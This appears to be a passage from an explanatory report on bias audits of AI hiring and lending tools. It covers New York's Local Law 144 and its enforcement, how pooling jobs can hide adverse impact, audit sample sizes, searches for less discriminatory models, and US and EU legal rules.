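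In the audits that gave enough information, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case. That share fell to 28% when Gerchick and colleagues assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as the rest. A published ratio can therefore establish little when many applicants are missing from it. Neither figure estimates how many tools break the four-fifths rule.

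### Enforcement by the city

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a critical review of its work. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had checked 32 companies' audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. All 32 companies had published an audit, so the comparison doesn't cover companies that ignored the law. Three quarters of the Comptroller's test calls about hiring tools to 311, the city's helpline, never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

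The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but this is weak reassurance because the department relies on complaints and fails to receive many of them. It fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, but Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells bias audits, report that it declined to research why so few people complain or to create a process for finding unreported violations.

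Enforcement may become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (November 2026) reported that the department had a larger budget, more staff and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who had made algorithmic decision-making an early priority. The law firm advised companies to list the automated hiring tools they use.

### How pooling hides a gap

Even a complete and honest audit can miss discrimination if it combines different jobs. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied about 4.2 million applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The applications date from 2018 to 2022, before New York's law took effect. All the employers used pymetrics, a company that had applicants play online games measuring traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each employer, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least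 50 current staff from random players, then recommended applicants who scored above 0.5. The company said it tried to remove bias from every model. It could not edit or block the research.

Across all jobs, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The impact ratio was 0.90, well above four fifths. The researchers then tested each job separately, as US guidelines on hiring do. They counted adverse impact only if the ratio was below four fifths and the difference was statistically significant.

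| Group | Impact ratio, all jobs together | Jobs with adverse impact on the group | Share of the group's applications that went to those jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 0.90 | 10.6% | 25.9% |
| Asian applicants | 0.91 | 5.3% | 14.7% |

If every group had been recommended for those jobs at the same rate as the most selected group, about 11,500 more applications from Black applicants and 29,300 more from Asian applicants would have gone forward.

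In Dunham (2026), *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, Bana explains the result with a hypothetical model that favours a group for warehouse jobs and disfavours it for finance jobs. The following example uses invented numbers.

| Job | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 350 of 500 (70%) | 250 of 500 (50%) | 1.00 |
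| Finance | 200 of 500 (40%) | 300 of 500 (60%) | 0.67 |
| Both together | 550 of 1,000 (55%) | 550 of 1,000 (55%) | 1.00 |

Pooling jobs can also hide a gap when no job favours the disadvantaged group. If a tool recommends 58% of both Black and White applicants for nine jobs, but 29% of Black and 58% of White applicants for a tenth job of the same size, the pooled ratio is still 0.95. Such dilution probably explains much of the Stanford result, because only 0.5% of jobs had an adverse impact on White applicants.

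New York's rules allow an audit to combine data from several employers, and Bommasani and colleagues point out that the city's worked example seems to combine data across their jobs too. Gerchick and colleagues found that audits posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, all covering tools from the vendor HireVue, probably included results from the same analyses. An applicant to one of these companies could not tell from its audit how that company's own use of the tool affected applicants.

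There is a good reason to pool, which is that many jobs have too few applicants to test alone. Suppose 40 Black and 40 White people apply for a job, and the tool recommends 16 and 22 of them, or 40% and 55%. The impact ratio is 0.73. The usual test for a difference between two rates gives

z = (0.55 − 0.40) / √[0.475 × 0.525 × (1/40 + 1/40)] = 1.34

where 0.475 is the rate for both groups together. The difference counts as statistically significant only if z is at least 1.96, which at these rates would take about 85 applicants in each group. Testing hundreds of jobs also produces some false alarms. Correcting for this reduced the number of jobs with adverse impact on Black applicants from 136 to 82. Auditors could reasonably report both pooled and separate results, and say which jobs had too few applicants to judge.

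The study covers a single vendor, and about 60% of applicants did not state their race. It can't show whether the rejected applicants would have done the jobs well or whether any employer broke the law. But it does show why each job should be tested separately, even when the average across employers looks reassuring.

### What each kind of audit can detect

Local Law 144 requires audits to compare only selection or scoring rates. Other audits compare errors across groups, or submit pairs of applications that differ only in one detail, such as the applicant's name.

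| What the audit compares | What the auditor needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rates | Decisions and group membership | Whether the tool selected the right people |
| Error rates | The same, plus true outcomes | Bias in the recorded outcomes |
| Matched pairs of applications | Access to the tool | Bias through features that the pairs share |

Selection rates are the easiest to check because the employer already knows whom it selected. But an impact ratio of 0.7 could mean that the tool rejects qualified Black applicants, or that the groups' qualifications differ. Error rates could distinguish these cases, but an employer can rarely calculate them because it doesn't learn how the applicants it rejected would have performed (the selective labels problem).

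None of these audits is designed to detect a badly chosen target, such as the hospital software's use of cost as a proxy for need. In *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) describe that software as "competently predicting the wrong thing". They want audits to establish who chose the objective, which alternatives they considered, and what justifies using any proxy for the real goal.

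The pymetrics models measured how closely an applicant resembled an employer's current staff, which is useful only if that resemblance predicts good work. If the employer had previously turned away good candidates from some groups, resemblance to its staff would be a poor way to judge who else could do the job.

### How many people an audit needs

Suppose a model wrongly flags 10% of innocent people in one group and 12% in another. An auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting this gap with a test that raises a false alarm only 5% of the time when no gap exists. The number of people needed in each group is

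n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.10 × 0.90 + 0.12 × 0.88] / (0.12 − 0.10)² ≈ 3,800

The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The term in square brackets measures how much the two rates vary by chance.

The 3,800 people in each group must all be truly innocent or, in a lender's case, applicants who would default. If 20% of applicants would default, the lender needs about 19,000 applicants in each group and must know how every loan turned out or would have turned out. Amsterdam's entire welfare pilot covered about 1,600 applications, too few to detect a two-point gap reliably.

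Large gaps can be detected with far fewer people. With rates of 10% and 20%, about 200 people in each group would be enough. The *Gender Shades* audit of face-analysis software needed only 1,270 portraits because some of the gaps it found exceeded 20 percentage points.

A small audit that finds no significant gap is weak evidence that a model is fair. With 400 innocent people in each group and observed rates of 10% and 12%, the margin of error on the difference is about four points. The second group's true rate could be anywhere from about two points lower than the first group's to six points higher. Reporting this range would be more informative than reporting only that the model passed.

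### Searching for a less discriminatory model

An audit that finds a gap doesn't show whether the company could have avoided it. In American law, this question arises in *disparate-impact* cases, which concern practices that disproportionately harm a group even if nobody intended it. A company can defend such a practice by showing that it serves a genuine business need. The company can still lose if the other side shows that a less discriminatory alternative would serve that need.

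With machine learning, an auditor can search systematically for a less biased alternative, because many different models often make about equally accurate predictions. The auditor trains a range of models, discards any that are noticeably less accurate than the current one, and compares the gaps between groups in the rest. This requires access to the company's training data, so an outsider usually can't do it alone.

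| Model | Accuracy | Group A approved | Group B approved | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 82.0% | 60% | 42% | 0.70 |
| Alternative 1 | 81.9% | 50% | 42% | 0.84 |
| Alternative 2 | 81.8% | 59% | 50% | 0.85 |
| Alternative 3 | 78.5% | 57% | 55% | 0.96 |

If the lender will accept a loss of half a percentage point in accuracy, it can consider the first two alternatives. Their impact ratios are almost the same, but the first achieves its ratio by approving fewer applicants from the favoured group. The lender should therefore compare each group's approval rate as well as the ratio. It should also test the chosen model on new applicants, because the best result among hundreds of models will be partly luck.

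Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues (2025), in *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, distinguish two ways to search for a less discriminatory model. A "vertical" search tries different settings for one type of model, while a "horizontal" search compares different types, such as regressions and decision trees. They suggest that organisations with few resources start with a horizontal search, and demonstrate it on American mortgage records from 2021. Like the Wisconsin mortgage data, these records contain lenders' decisions but not repayments, so an "equally accurate" alternative may only be equally good at predicting lenders' past decisions.

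A search can also fail. It would fail for the lender with 800 past loans, because that lender needed better information about its applicants and could not get it by retraining.

### American limits on separate cut-offs

The search is especially useful in the United States because the law often forbids a more direct correction. Since 1991, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on job discrimination, has barred employers from adjusting scores on employment tests or using different cut-offs because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders from treating applicants differently because of race or sex. American employers and lenders therefore generally can't use separate cut-offs for these groups, even though separate cut-offs did best in Cruz and Hardt's benchmark.

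The law is less settled on methods that use group membership to build a model but then apply one rule to everyone. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had thrown out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because too few Black candidates had scored high enough. The court said the city needed strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. But it said that before giving a test, employers may consider how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity.

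This distinction seems to favour searching for a better model before deployment over changing a model's decisions afterwards. The same argument may support data repair and fairness-aware training, although the case did not concern machine learning. A fairness-trained model that takes race as an input would be harder to defend, because it can have the same effect as separate cut-offs for each racial group.

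Federal pressure to look for disparate impact has weakened. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, and Bommasani and colleagues consider the effect on future employment policy unclear. But the order did not repeal Title VII, and people can still sue. Derek Mobley, a Black job seeker, is suing Workday, a large supplier of screening software, after companies that used the software rejected him more than 100 times. According to Dunham, the judge has ruled that federal discrimination law can treat Workday as an employer because it does screening that its clients would otherwise do themselves.

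Some states are adding their own rules. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) describes an Illinois law, in force since January 2026, that forbids employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect and from using ZIP codes as a proxy for protected groups. From October 2027, Connecticut will require employers to tell people when an automated tool substantially influences a job decision. Neither state requires an annual audit like New York's, but employers in both have a reason to test their tools for bias. An Illinois employer can break the law without intending to discriminate, and Connecticut courts may consider evidence of anti-bias testing when they judge a discrimination claim.

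### European rules on training data

The European Union's AI Act deals more directly with the data. It classes many systems used in hiring, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits as high-risk. Article 10 requires developers of these systems to use data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must also look for biases that could affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take appropriate steps to prevent and reduce them.

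Article 10's requirements on errors and representativeness work well for wrong labels and for people missing from the data. They are less helpful when accurate records describe an unequal society. Such records could still lead to illegal discrimination, so a developer can't ignore that risk just because the records are correct. But Article 10 does not say which fairness measure to use, or whether to alter the records or constrain the model.

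To look for racial bias, a developer usually needs to know people's race, which EU data protection law generally forbids processing. Article 10 of the AI Act makes an exception for detecting and correcting bias in high-risk systems. The developer must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must also restrict access to the data, keep it from other parties, and delete it after correcting the bias or at the end of the retention period, whichever comes first. The exception covers specially protected data, such as ethnicity, religion and health. Sex and age are not in this category, so developers can test for sex and age bias under the ordinary data protection rules.

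American lenders have a similar problem. Outside mortgage lending, federal rules generally stop them from asking applicants about race, so many estimate it from names and addresses. Errors in these estimates can hide a real gap between racial groups, as they did when VantageScore's developer used ZIP codes to test its credit score.

The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2, 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit. It also proposed moving the exception for sensitive data into a separate article and extending it to other AI systems and to organisations that use AI without developing it. In August 2026 Ragnedda and Ruiu reported that a political agreement had postponed the high-risk requirements while officials completed the standards and guidance. European laws against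 discrimination still apply, so an employer or lender can be liable for a biased model before Article 10 takes effect.
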